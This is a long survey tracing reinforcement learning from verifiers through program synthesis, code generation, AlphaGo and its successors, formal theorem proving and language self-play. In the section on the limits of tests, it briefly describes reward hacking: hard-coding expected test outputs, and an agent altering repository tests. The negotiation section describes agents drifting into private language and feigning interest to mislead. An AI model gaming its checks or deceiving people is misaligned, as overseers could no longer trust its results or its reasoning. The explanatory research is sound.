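| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
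|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | below 10% | below 10% |
| Iterative maximum likelihood | 36.8% | 70.1% |
| Maximum marginal likelihood | 39.7% | 70.7% |
| MAPO | 42.3% | 72.2% |
| MAPO without the minimum weight | below 10% | below 10% |
| MAPO without the record of past attempts | below 10% | below 10% |

The methods in the second, third and fourth rows all learned from stored successes, and they beat REINFORCE by much more than they differed from each other. Finding and keeping successful programs therefore mattered much more than how the update weighted them. On WikiSQL's test questions, MAPO got 72.6 percent right without any example queries to learn from. Seq2SQL, which had example queries to imitate, had reached 59.4 percent, and the best supervised system reached 78.5 percent.

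The two fixes seem to conflict, because Guu and colleagues spread the weight more evenly over successful programs, while Liang and colleagues say equal weights make iterative maximum likelihood prone to spurious programs. Their example is a model that answers "what is two times two" by computing 2 + 2. Timing may explain the difference. Guu and colleagues suggest that even weights help early in training, when the model's probabilities are still unreliable, but reduce accuracy later. By then the model has seen many examples, and a spurious reading of "yellow hat" that works in one usually fails in the next, unlike a correct reading, which works in all of them.

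This also explains why checking only final answers can work for mathematics. A flawed solution sometimes reaches the right number, but the same flaw rarely does so across many problems. The risk is greatest when there are few possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, for example, a wrong method succeeds about half the time.

Several months before MAPO, Google researchers trained a network using only a memory of good programs, without a policy gradient. In *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018), the network repeatedly learned to imitate the best programs it had found so far, and this worked better than REINFORCE. It wrote programs in BF, a language with only eight commands, for tasks such as reversing a list. Abolafia and colleagues stressed that their method needed only "a verifier" to score a program's output, a term also used in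 RLVR. But they found a reward of 0 or 1 too sparse to learn from, so they gave partial credit for outputs close to the right one. They also trained a new network for every task, so the method searched for a single program and didn't produce a model that could solve new problems.

### Many programs for one specification

Karel is a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid, where it can pick up and put down markers. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) gave a model five pairs of grids, each showing the world before and after an unknown program ran. The model had to write a program that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. It earned a reward of 1 if its program worked on these five pairs and on a sixth it hadn't seen, and 0 otherwise.

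Many programs can fit the same five pairs. One program might repeat three steps four times: put down a marker, move forward, turn left. Another might repeat the same steps until the robot reaches a square that already has a marker. Both lay four markers in a square and stop. If the first is the reference, supervised training penalizes the second, although it is just as good. Bunel and colleagues called this program aliasing. It is a more general form of the query-order problem from Seq2SQL.

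They trained models on one million example programs and, separately, on 10,000. Every version with reinforcement learning started from the supervised model.

| Training | Works on all six pairs | Identical to the reference | Works, after 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 71.91% | 39.94% | 12.58% |
| REINFORCE | 68.39% | 34.74% | 0% |
| Beam-search candidates | 75.72% | 8.21% | 25.28% |
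| The same, plus an objective for variety | 76.20% | 31.25% | 23.72% |
| The same, plus a reward for finishing quickly | 77.12% | 32.17% | 24.24% |

The best model was 5.2 points more accurate than the supervised one but reproduced the reference less often, as one would expect if the reward no longer trained it to copy. The last step also rewarded programs that ran faster, so not all of the improvement came from rewarding correctness. A larger supervised network reached 73.67 percent, so extra parameters alone could have provided about a third of the gain. The reward helped more when there was little training data, roughly doubling the supervised model's accuracy.

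Plain REINFORCE made the model worse. Bunel and colleagues point out that after supervised training, a model tends to sample the same few programs repeatedly, which wastes most of the samples. Their version of REINFORCE also had no baseline, so a failed program produced no update.

The version with beam search took a set of different candidates, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 and maximized the average reward of the set. This is minimum risk training from translation, with α = 1 and a different way of choosing the candidates. The increase from 68.39 to 75.72 percent therefore reflects both more varied candidates and a built-in baseline, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

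The objective for variety aimed to get at least one right program out of several attempts. If q is the share of the candidates' probability that belongs to wrong programs, the model maximizes:

1 − q^C

where C is the number of attempts. In today's terms, this is training for pass@k instead of pass@1. Bunel and colleagues had a reason to want it. When they counted a problem as solved if any of the model's 50 most likely programs worked, the supervised model led with 86.37 percent, against 85.38 for the best reinforced model and 83.49 for the one without the variety objective. Without that objective, the top candidates were often the same program with useless moves added, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. The dispute over whether RLVR narrows a reasoning model's range of solutions is about the same pattern.

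Bunel and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without supervised training first, but couldn't get good results. They note that translation researchers had already had the same problem. So by 2018, researchers knew how to reward a model for writing programs that work, but they still needed to start with a model that could write some working programs.

### CodeRL: unit tests as the reward

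Programmers routinely write test cases, called unit tests, for almost any kind of program, including programs in general-purpose languages such as Python. By 2022, language models trained on public code could write programs that passed such tests often enough for the models to learn from the results.

Like Zhong and colleagues' Seq2SQL, *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) came from Salesforce. The researchers started with a 770-million-parameter version of CodeT5, a language model for code, which they pretrained on public programs. They then used APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from programming websites, half for training and half for testing. Each problem has, on average, about 21 tests and 23 correct solutions.

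Training began with supervised learning on the correct solutions. The model then wrote its own programs, and software ran them against the tests. A program that failed to compile scored −1, one that crashed scored −0.6, one that ran but failed a test scored −0.3, and one that passed every test scored +1. The graded scale let a weak model learn even from failed programs, since a program that runs is closer to a solution than one that doesn't.

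The baseline was the reward of the model's greedy program, as in self-critical captioning. A wrong program can therefore have a positive advantage. If the greedy program crashes and the sampled one runs but fails a test, the sample's advantage is −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training makes the sampled program more likely.

Le and colleagues also trained a critic, a smaller network that reads a program and predicts which of the four outcomes it will have. The critic's role differed from its role in PPO, because it decided how to divide the credit or blame among the tokens:

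update = (r(sample) − r(greedy)) × Σ q(token) × ∇log π(token | problem, earlier tokens)

Here q is the probability that the critic assigns, at that token, to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a sampled program doesn't compile and the greedy one only fails a test, so the advantage is −0.7. The update is scaled by −0.63 at a token where the critic assigns a compile error a probability of 0.9, and by −0.07 where it assigns 0.1. Because q depends on the sampled program, the update no longer equals the true gradient on average. Le and colleagues accepted this because one misplaced space can break a Python program, and penalizing every token equally would penalize the correct parts too.

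The full system solved 2.69 percent of the test problems in one attempt, the best result on APPS at the time. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on APPS only with supervised learning, solved 1.82 percent. The paper's comparisons, which used beam search to choose programs, show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

| Training after the supervised start | Problems solved in one attempt |
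|---|---|
| None | 2.00% |
| More supervised training | 1.50% |
| The same, with the model's own programs added as if correct | 1.76% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.64% |
| Reinforcement and supervised learning together | 2.20% |

The complete method scored 0.2 percentage points higher than stopping after the initial supervised training, or about 10 more problems out of 5,000. Reinforcement learning alone made the model worse, as plain REINFORCE had on Karel. The combined method solved 1.62 percent of problems without the critic and only 1.36 percent without the greedy baseline, so a poorly designed update lowered the score by more than the reward raised it.

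Better pretraining helped more than the reward did. Adding next-token prediction to the pretraining raised the success rate from 1.56 to 2.00 percent before any reinforcement learning. Nearly all the sampled programs were wrong, so the model learned mostly from the differences between kinds of failure. After training, its programs had fewer compile errors but more crashes.

Unlike in the Karel experiment, CodeRL's lead over the supervised model on the hardest problems grew as the number of attempts rose to 200. Le and colleagues think that training the model on its own samples encouraged it to explore. Continuing the supervised training alongside reinforcement learning may also have kept the programs varied.

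CodeRL matters to this history mainly because it drew its methods from reinforcement learning research outside RLHF. Le and colleagues take their estimator from Williams. They cite Ranzato, Bahdanau, Rennie and their colleagues for reinforcement learning on text and captions, and Guu, Bunel, Liang and Zhong for reinforcement learning on programs. The only RLHF paper they cite is the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, and they cite it only when discussing limitations, to support the idea that reinforcement learning could also fit code to human preferences. They don't cite the PPO paper.

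A few months before ChatGPT appeared, researchers were training a pretrained language model with rewards from a verifier, using methods that did not come from human-feedback research. They had the right kind of training loop, but the model solved only one problem in 50, so it had few correct solutions to learn from.

### AlphaCode: tests as a filter

AlphaCode, which DeepMind introduced that year, used tests mainly after training. It generated a very large number of programs for each problem, ran them on the few example tests in the problem statement, discarded those that failed and submitted a handful of the rest. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version with 41 billion parameters solved 21.0 percent of one set of contest problems when it could submit ten out of 1,000 programs. With a million programs per problem, AlphaCode solved 34.2 percent.

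Filtering avoids the difficulties of policy gradients and needs only one success among thousands of failures. But it doesn't improve the model, so every new problem requires the same amount of sampling. Training on test results takes more compute at first but should make each later attempt better.

The two approaches can also work together. CodeRL ran the example tests on its finished programs. If any passed, it used promising parts of them as starting points for new programs, and if none passed, it tried to repair the failures. With 1,000 programs per problem, this raised the share of APPS problems with at least one correct program from 17.78 to 20.98 percent. With five submissions chosen from 1,000 programs, CodeRL solved 12.62 percent of the problems, while a one-billion-parameter AlphaCode model solved 11.42 percent with five chosen from 50,000.

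### Code training adopts the tools of RLHF

After InstructGPT, researchers who trained models on test results began to borrow from human-feedback research. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Shojaee, Jain and colleagues at Virginia Tech presented PPOCoder, which they believed was the first system to combine a pretrained code model with PPO. PPOCoder used the same four reward levels as CodeRL. Shojaee and colleagues cite the original 2017 PPO paper but say that InstructGPT inspired their KL penalty.

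Shojaee and colleagues used the penalty in place of the supervised objective that CodeRL had kept alongside the reward, arguing that continued training on reference programs leads to memorization. But because compiler and test results give so little information, they added partial credit for matching a reference program's structure and data flow. This partly brings back the problem Bunel and colleagues had wanted to remove, since a correct program with an unusual structure receives a lower reward than one that resembles the reference.

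Two other systems tried to assign credit more precisely to parts of a program. RLTF, from 2023, generated fresh programs throughout training and used error messages to locate the faulty lines. Like CodeRL, it used a policy gradient with a baseline rather than PPO, so its optimizer didn't come from RLHF. StepCoder, from 2024, used PPO, and some of its developers at Fudan University had earlier studied how to make PPO stable for RLHF. StepCoder first had the model complete only the last part of a correct solution, then gradually required it to write more, much as MIXER had gradually increased how much of a sentence the model wrote. It also ignored lines that the tests never ran when updating the model.

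Gehring and colleagues at Meta borrowed the most from human-feedback research when they developed RLEF. They used PPO, which they described as a common choice for fine-tuning language models, citing Ziegler and Ouyang. They also used a KL penalty. They started from the Instruct versions of Meta's Llama models, which had already learned to follow instructions, partly from human preferences, so they didn't need a separate supervised phase.

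The model had up to three attempts at each contest problem. After each attempt, software ran the program on public tests and added any failures or error messages to the conversation. Once the program passed the public tests or the attempts ran out, software ran it on a private set of tests. The model received a reward of +1 if the program passed them all and −1 if it failed any. Each attempt without valid code received a penalty of 0.2.

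| Llama 3.1 model and number of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, up to 3 attempts | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| 70 billion parameters, up to 3 attempts | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| 70 billion parameters, 10 submissions from 100 programs | 50.3% | 54.5% |

The large model gained 12.6 points, far more than any model gained with CodeRL. The most likely reason is that it was stronger before training, when it already solved more than a quarter of the problems, but the training method also differed.

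Much of the improvement came from using feedback better. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model did about as well with three independent attempts as with three attempts that used error feedback. After training, it solved 30.3 percent of the problems with independent attempts and 40.1 percent with feedback. The smaller model got worse at independent attempts but better at repairs. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the real error messages with messages from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired far fewer programs, so they were using the messages rather than just making three different guesses.

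Gehring and colleagues suggest that training on test results could partly replace instruction tuning when a program can check the answers. This training raised an older 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 3.2 to 12.1 percent, above the 10.5 percent of its better-tuned successor. That is some evidence for the suggestion, although the older model had also been instruction-tuned.

Later work on code also borrowed from RLHF. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) uses PPO with a KL penalty, which penalizes each token for moving away from an earlier policy. It credits that penalty to a 2021 paper, apparently OpenAI's work on summarizing books with human feedback. The borrowing shows that researchers found these methods convenient, but not that they needed them. RLTF did without PPO, and CodeRL used neither PPO nor a KL penalty. None of these papers tests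 the same strong model with and without the borrowed parts, so we can't tell from them how much slower progress on code would have been without RLHF.

The papers also differ in how finely they assign credit. CodeRL, RLTF and StepCoder tried to distinguish good parts of a program from bad ones, but Gehring and colleagues got their best early results by giving every token in a response the same advantage, as GRPO usually does. Finer credit may matter most for weak models, which need to learn from their failed programs. A strong model produces enough complete successes for errors in assigning credit to average out.

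### From single programs to repositories, and the limits of tests

In 2025, developers extended these rewards from contest problems to real software. A software-engineering agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands over many steps to complete a task, such as fixing a reported bug. When the agent finishes, a verifier applies its changes and runs the project's tests, including some that failed because of the bug and others that passed before and should still pass. DeepSWE, an open project from that year, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B this way with a variant of GRPO.

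Running such tests takes a lot of computing resources, because each attempt needs its own working copy of the software. Meta's SWE-RL, also from 2025, did without them by rewarding changes for their textual similarity to the project developers' own fix. This made training on many repositories practical, but a correct fix earns less reward if it looks different from the developers', a problem that Seq2SQL had tried to avoid.

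Tests are an imperfect verifier even when cost is no obstacle. They check a program on a limited number of inputs, so a faulty program can pass. Le and colleagues found that programs passed the few example tests in a problem statement much more often than the fuller hidden set. How much this matters depends on the model. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and a share f of the wrong ones, and the model is right with probability p. The share of rewarded programs that are wrong is then:

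f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

The same tests can be a much less reliable source of rewards for a weak model than for a strong one. If 5 percent of wrong programs pass the tests (f = 0.05), a model that is right half the time gets about 5 percent of its rewards for wrong programs. A model that is right 2 percent of the time, as CodeRL's was, gets 71 percent of its rewards for wrong programs.

The analysis by Rad and colleagues suggests that training can still succeed in both cases, because correct programs pass the tests much more often than wrong ones. But this argument works best when the tests' mistakes are scattered. If one kind of wrong program always passes, it earns the same reward as a correct program, and the model can learn to produce it every time. The simplest example is a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. This is a spurious program in Guu and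 colleagues' sense, except that it works on every problem whose tests the model can see.

The usual defence is to hide some of the tests. Bunel and colleagues held back a sixth pair of grids, and Gehring and colleagues kept their private tests separate partly so that the model couldn't copy expected outputs from the error messages. Hidden tests make memorized outputs useless, but an agent with access to the whole repository may be able to find or change the tests unless the developers run the final check somewhere the agent can't reach.

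Tests can also be too strict. A test that requires particular wording in an error message will reject a sound program that words it differently, and a time limit will reject a correct but slow one. In one of Le and colleagues' examples, the model found the right method, but its program timed out because it computed two huge factorials where one was enough. Whether to count that as a failure depends on what the developer wants. Most test suites also don't check qualities such as readability and security, so a model can pass every test with code that no maintainer would accept.

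Even a good set of tests checks only a sample of a program's behaviour. Board games and formal proofs don't have this problem, because the rules determine the result of every game and a proof checker examines every step.

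## Self-play and search: from board games to proofs and language

Games gave researchers a reliable verifier and were also well suited to self-play and search. A program that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, so the task gets harder as the program improves. The program can also use the rules to try out moves before choosing one. This search usually finds better moves than the first choice of the program's neural network, and the network can then learn from them.

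### AlphaGo: REINFORCE against earlier versions

A Go position typically allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind began building AlphaGo by training a 13-layer network to imitate human players (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). After training on about 30 million positions from human games, the network predicted the human move 57 percent of the time.

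They then improved a copy of this network by self-play. The copy played whole games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from learning tricks that worked only against its current self. A win counted as z = +1 and a loss as z = −1, and REINFORCE adjusted every move in the game by the same amount:

update = z × Σ ∇log π(move | position)

This is the same update that the translation papers used, applied to a game instead of a sentence. The run took one day on 50 GPUs and covered 1.28 million games. The resulting network won more than 80 percent of its games against the version that only imitated people. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 percent against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move.

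This stage of AlphaGo closely resembles RLVR, with imitation of human games in place of pretraining and the rules of Go in place of an answer checker.

The full AlphaGo also used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. In each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to it, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to a position. Move A has a probability of 0.8, 90 visits and an average result of 0.50, so its score is 0.59. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 10 visits and an average result of 0.45, so its score is 0.63. The next simulation tries B because it has been explored less. If B's results stay good,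 it collects more visits, and when the search ends the program plays the most visited move.

When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo estimated the winner in two ways and averaged the estimates. It played the game out quickly with a simpler policy, and it used a value network to predict the result from the position alone. Silver and colleagues trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. An earlier attempt that used many positions from each game had failed because the network memorized the results.

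The network trained to imitate people worked better in the search than the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The pass@k results of Yue and colleagues suggest a similar trade-off in language models.

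### AlphaGo Zero: learning from the search

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that started from random parameters and had two outputs, a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the game's result.

In every position of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. The number of visits to each move gave a new set of probabilities, π, from which the program chose its move. When the game ended, the rules supplied the result z. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimized this loss:

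loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(move) log p(move)

The first term trains the network to predict results. The second is cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining, but the target is the search's move probabilities instead of the next word of a human text. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1 and the search gives it 0.6, training pushes the network toward 0.6. The next search then starts from better estimates.

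In AlphaGo Zero, the result of a game affects the choice of moves only through the value estimates that guide the search, whereas in REINFORCE it directly multiplies the gradient of a move's log-probability. AlphaGo Zero is therefore further from RLVR than the original AlphaGo was, although people compare it to RLVR more often because of its name and its lack of human data.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training.

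Most of the final program's strength still depended on searching during play. After a longer, 40-day training run, it was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The same network without search was rated 3,055, well below the 3,739 of the program that beat Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero could start from random parameters because every game of Go has a winner, so even two random players produce some wins to learn from. A language model with random parameters would almost never solve a mathematics problem, and it has no equally weak opponent to beat.

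### Expert iteration as a general algorithm

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same loop independently and gave it a general form, expert iteration. They call the network the apprentice and the slower, stronger search the expert. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Build an expert by letting the apprentice guide a search.
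2. Let the apprentice play against itself, and collect positions from the games.
3. Run the expert on each position and record its preferred moves.
4. Train the apprentice to imitate those preferences.
5. Build a new expert around the improved apprentice, and return to step 2.

This loop works only if the expert is better than the apprentice and the apprentice can learn what the expert finds. Anthony and colleagues tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Their tree search won 97 percent of games against the plain version when they added a trained network, but only 56 percent when they instead doubled the number of simulations.

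Expert iteration also learned faster and more steadily than the REINFORCE method from AlphaGo. Anthony and colleagues attribute the steadiness to the search, which considers several possible replies and so doesn't overfit to the current opponent. With 10,000 simulations per move on each side, their final program won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion. They estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

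The algorithm doesn't require a board game or even a search tree. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) used it without a tree. Liang and colleagues had already used a similar loop for database queries, with beam search as the expert and the query's result as the test. The simplest expert samples many answers and keeps the correct ones, which is how STaR applied the idea to written reasoning in 2022.

### A proof checker in place of the rules

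Formal mathematics let researchers apply the loop to text while keeping a strict verifier. Proof assistants such as Metamath and Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from axioms or earlier theorems. A prover usually works backwards from the statement it has to prove, called the goal. Each step, or tactic, replaces a goal with simpler subgoals, and the proof is complete when none remain.

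A Metamath proof that 3 + 2 = 5 can use 4 + 1 as an intermediate term. This leaves two subgoals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is the definition of 5. The hard part is coming up with "4 + 1", which doesn't appear in the goal. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) expected language models to be good at inventing such terms. Sutskever, who had co-written the first AlphaGo paper, and Polu also compared proving theorems to playing Go.

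OpenAI's GPT-f used a 774-million-parameter Transformer that read a goal and wrote a proof step. It sampled 32 steps for each goal, and a verifier rejected the invalid ones. The search then moved to the open goal that the model had reached with the most confidence.

After each round of searches, Polu and Sutskever added the new proofs to the training data. They also labelled every goal as proved or unproved and trained the model to predict the label, which gave them a value function to guide the next round. Two rounds raised the share of validation theorems proved from 42.6 to 47.2 percent. Without the value function, the share rose only to 43.2 percent, so the value function accounted for most of the gain.

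With a larger search and 32 attempts per theorem, GPT-f proved 56.2 percent of the test theorems, while the best earlier system had proved 21.2 percent. The starting model mattered here too. A model of the same size proved 31.6 percent of the validation theorems without pretraining, 39.6 percent after pretraining on web text, and 42.6 percent after further pretraining on mathematics and code. The maintainers of Metamath's library accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones.

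In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human comparisons of summaries. That same year, another OpenAI team trained GPT-f, a pretrained language model, on its own outputs, using a program to judge them. According to *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024), GPT-f became the usual template for provers that use search.

### A curriculum instead of an opponent

A prover has no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level. If a theorem is too hard, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues argued that the main benefit of self-play is the curriculum it creates. They replaced the opponent with a large set of statements of varied difficulty, most of which didn't need to come with proofs. As the model learned from the easy ones, it would become able to prove harder ones.

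They tested this on 5,600 computer-generated inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. Repeated search with a fixed model proved none of the 800 hardest statements. Expert iteration, which retrained the model on its successful proofs between rounds, proved six. Six is a small number, and the original model may already have had a tiny chance of proving them, as in the dispute over RLVR.

To prepare the model for competition problems, Polu and colleagues translated 327 exercises into Lean by hand, and the model eventually proved 100 of them. They evaluated it on miniF2F, a set of formal problems mostly from school competitions. With 64 attempts per problem, expert iteration raised the test score from 33.6 to 36.6 percent. Polu and colleagues say the model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial reasoning steps.

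### HyperTree Proof Search

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, by Lample, Lachaux and colleagues at Meta (2022), brought proof search closer to the method used by AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi. They had to adapt AlphaZero's method because a prover must prove every subgoal that a tactic creates, while a Go program can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies. Mistakes are also harder to recover from than in Go, because a bad tactic often leaves an unprovable subgoal.

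HyperTree Proof Search follows all the subgoals of a chosen tactic at once. A critic estimates the chance of proving each open goal, and the search multiplies these estimates to value a tactic. If a tactic leaves two subgoals with chances of 0.5 and 0.4, its value is 0.2. The results of each finished search go straight into training, so the model improves continuously instead of in a few large rounds.

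Lample and colleagues compared several kinds of training data for the policy. The table shows results on Metamath theorems and on Equations, a simpler system they built for proving identities.

| Steps that the model learned to imitate | Metamath | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| The search's preferences, as in AlphaZero | 51.6% | 37.5% |
| All proofs found for the theorem | 57.4% | 37.5% |
| The shortest proof found for the theorem | 68.6% | 71.3% |
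| The shortest proofs of all solved goals | 65.0% | 78.1% |

Training the model to copy how often the search visited each step, which had worked so well in Go, did worst. This is probably because most of the steps a prover tries lead nowhere, so visit counts are a poor measure of a step's value. Training only on short, verified proofs worked much better and is closer to how language models later learned from their own correct answers.

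Training on proof searches raised the share of unseen Metamath theorems the system proved within 32 attempts from 61.2 to 72.4 percent. The system proved 82.6 percent of the validation theorems at some point during training, but it had practised on those statements. On the miniF2F test problems, the best version proved 41.0 percent, compared with 36.6 percent for the earlier system by Polu and colleagues. A version trained for one day reached 38.9 percent with about a ninth of the earlier system's GPU time.

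None of this would work starting from a randomly initialized model. Lample and colleagues note that such a model would never produce a valid tactic, so they first trained theirs on mathematical papers and human-written proofs.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof combined these ideas on a far larger scale. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter network that generates Lean tactics and estimates how many more steps a proof needs. DeepMind pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs.

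To create training problems for AlphaProof, a language model based on Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with several translations for many of the problems. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and could learn from success at either. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because they were still precise mathematical claims.

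Each tactic carries a one-point penalty, which favors short proofs. When a proof splits into independent branches, only the longest one counts, so the penalty for branches of three and seven tactics is seven points instead of ten. The main training run used about 80,000 days of computation on Google's TPU chips. Training made the search stronger and more efficient. The final network solved about 30 percent of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems outside geometry with 300 simulations each, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations.

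For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after it was given the problem. A language model generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof ran its training loop on them. On past Olympiad problems and a set of university competition problems, this raised the share solved by about 15 percentage points compared with a long tree search.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, after days of computation. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to four of six and the combined score to the level of a silver medallist. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the result that July, two months before OpenAI previewed o1.

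Hubert and colleagues took the core of their method from AlphaZero and did not need human preferences to reward proofs. The translator is less clearly independent of human-feedback research because it came from a family of general-purpose language models.

Researchers were still working on tree search for proofs in late 2026, when *Reap* (2026) examined Monte Carlo proof search with a lightweight model.

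### Why self-play was harder in open language

Conversation has no rules that determine who has won or which sentences are legal. Researchers can add a score for completing some task, but two copies of a model may then complete it in ways that no person would understand, because a private code earns the same reward as English if both copies can use it.

Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook ran into this problem in *Deal or No Deal?*, a 2017 paper on negotiation. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own values for the items and couldn't see the other's. An agent's score was the total value of the items it received, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a model on 5,808 conversations between people, then used REINFORCE to make it negotiate better.

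When both agents learned at once, their language drifted away from English. To prevent this, Lewis and colleagues froze one agent so that its language stayed close to the human data, and the other agent had to remain intelligible to it. They also continued supervised training on human conversations, with one such update after every four reinforcement-learning updates. This mix of supervised and reinforcement learning resembles the objective that Paulus and colleagues used the same year to keep their summaries readable.

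The trained agent got better deals from the frozen one. It also learned to feign interest in an item it didn't want so it could later give the item up as a concession. But when it bargained hard with people, they sometimes walked away without a deal.

Lewis and colleagues also added a simple form of search. Before replying, the agent generated several candidate messages, simulated the rest of the conversation after each one and chose the message with the best average score. This improved its results, but the simulations were only as good as the model's predictions of what the other side would say. Those predictions can't be exact, unlike a Go program's calculation of the position that follows a move.

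Language can drift in meaning while remaining fluent. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela trained one agent to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. They rewarded both agents for the German result, and the English deteriorated. A language model could keep the English grammatical, but a grammatical sentence can still mean the wrong thing. The best results came from also tying the English sentence to a matching picture.

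Reasoning models show a milder form of drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning because the reward covered the answer and the format but not readability. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language. A reasoning model has no partner to develop a private code with, which removes one cause of drift, but its reward also doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand its reasoning.

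### Language self-play with an outside check

Researchers returned to self-play for language models in 2025, mostly on tasks with a verifier. In *Absolute Zero*, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent programming tasks and solve them. In each task, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. A Python interpreter checked whether each task was valid and each answer correct.

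The reward for inventing a task depended on how often the model could solve it:

reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the success rate is 0

A task gets a reward of 0.75 if the model solves it in a quarter of its attempts, and zero if the model always or never solves it. This reward keeps the difficulty near the edge of the model's ability, as an opponent would in a game. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained this way, with no human-written problems in this phase, gained an average of 10.2 points across mathematics and programming benchmarks. Part of that gain may come from the starting model, since Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improve even with random rewards.

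SPIRAL, a project by Bo Liu and colleagues from the same year, used actual games. Two copies of a language model played tic-tac-toe, a simple card game called Kuhn poker and a trading game, and wrote out their reasoning before each move. After training on Kuhn poker alone, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored roughly 8 points higher on mathematics and general reasoning tests, although the training included no mathematics problems.

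In SPIRAL, both copies of the model kept learning, an arrangement that had ruined the English of Lewis's negotiators. Kuhn poker gives the copies little reason to develop a code, because one player's gain is the other's loss and they exchange only legal moves, such as a bet or a fold. The researchers needed a separate baseline for each seat, because the rules may favor one seat. With a shared baseline, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

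Later projects tried to extend self-play to subjects without an interpreter or a rulebook. R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, had one model write mathematics problems for another and treated the solver's most common answer as correct. As the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79 to 63 percent. The solver still improved, even though a growing share of the answers it trained on were its own errors.

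SPICE, also from 2025, had one model write questions from a document that was hidden from the model answering them, so the answer key came from a source outside both models. *Self-Play SWE-RL*, from Meta, had an agent insert bugs into real software and then repair them, with tests to define each bug. The agent gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. These projects suggest that a model can safely invent its own problems as long as the standard for a correct solution comes from outside the model.

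### What reasoning models kept

Of the systems described here, the published training method for DeepSeek-R1-Zero most resembles AlphaGo's self-play stage from 2016, except that the model trains on a fixed set of problems instead of playing against earlier versions of itself. The method uses no search tree or value network.

DeepSeek tried tree search, but the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists it among the team's unsuccessful attempts. Inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the researchers prompted a model to mark separate steps in its reasoning so that a search could branch between them. They used a value model to guide the search toward answers, then trained both models on the results, intending to repeat the cycle.

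Two difficulties stopped them. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, and when they limited how many the search could explore from each point, the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on the value model to judge every step, and they struggled to train one that was accurate enough. They concluded that tree search with a good value model could help a finished model find better answers, but that using it to improve the model repeatedly remained a major challenge.

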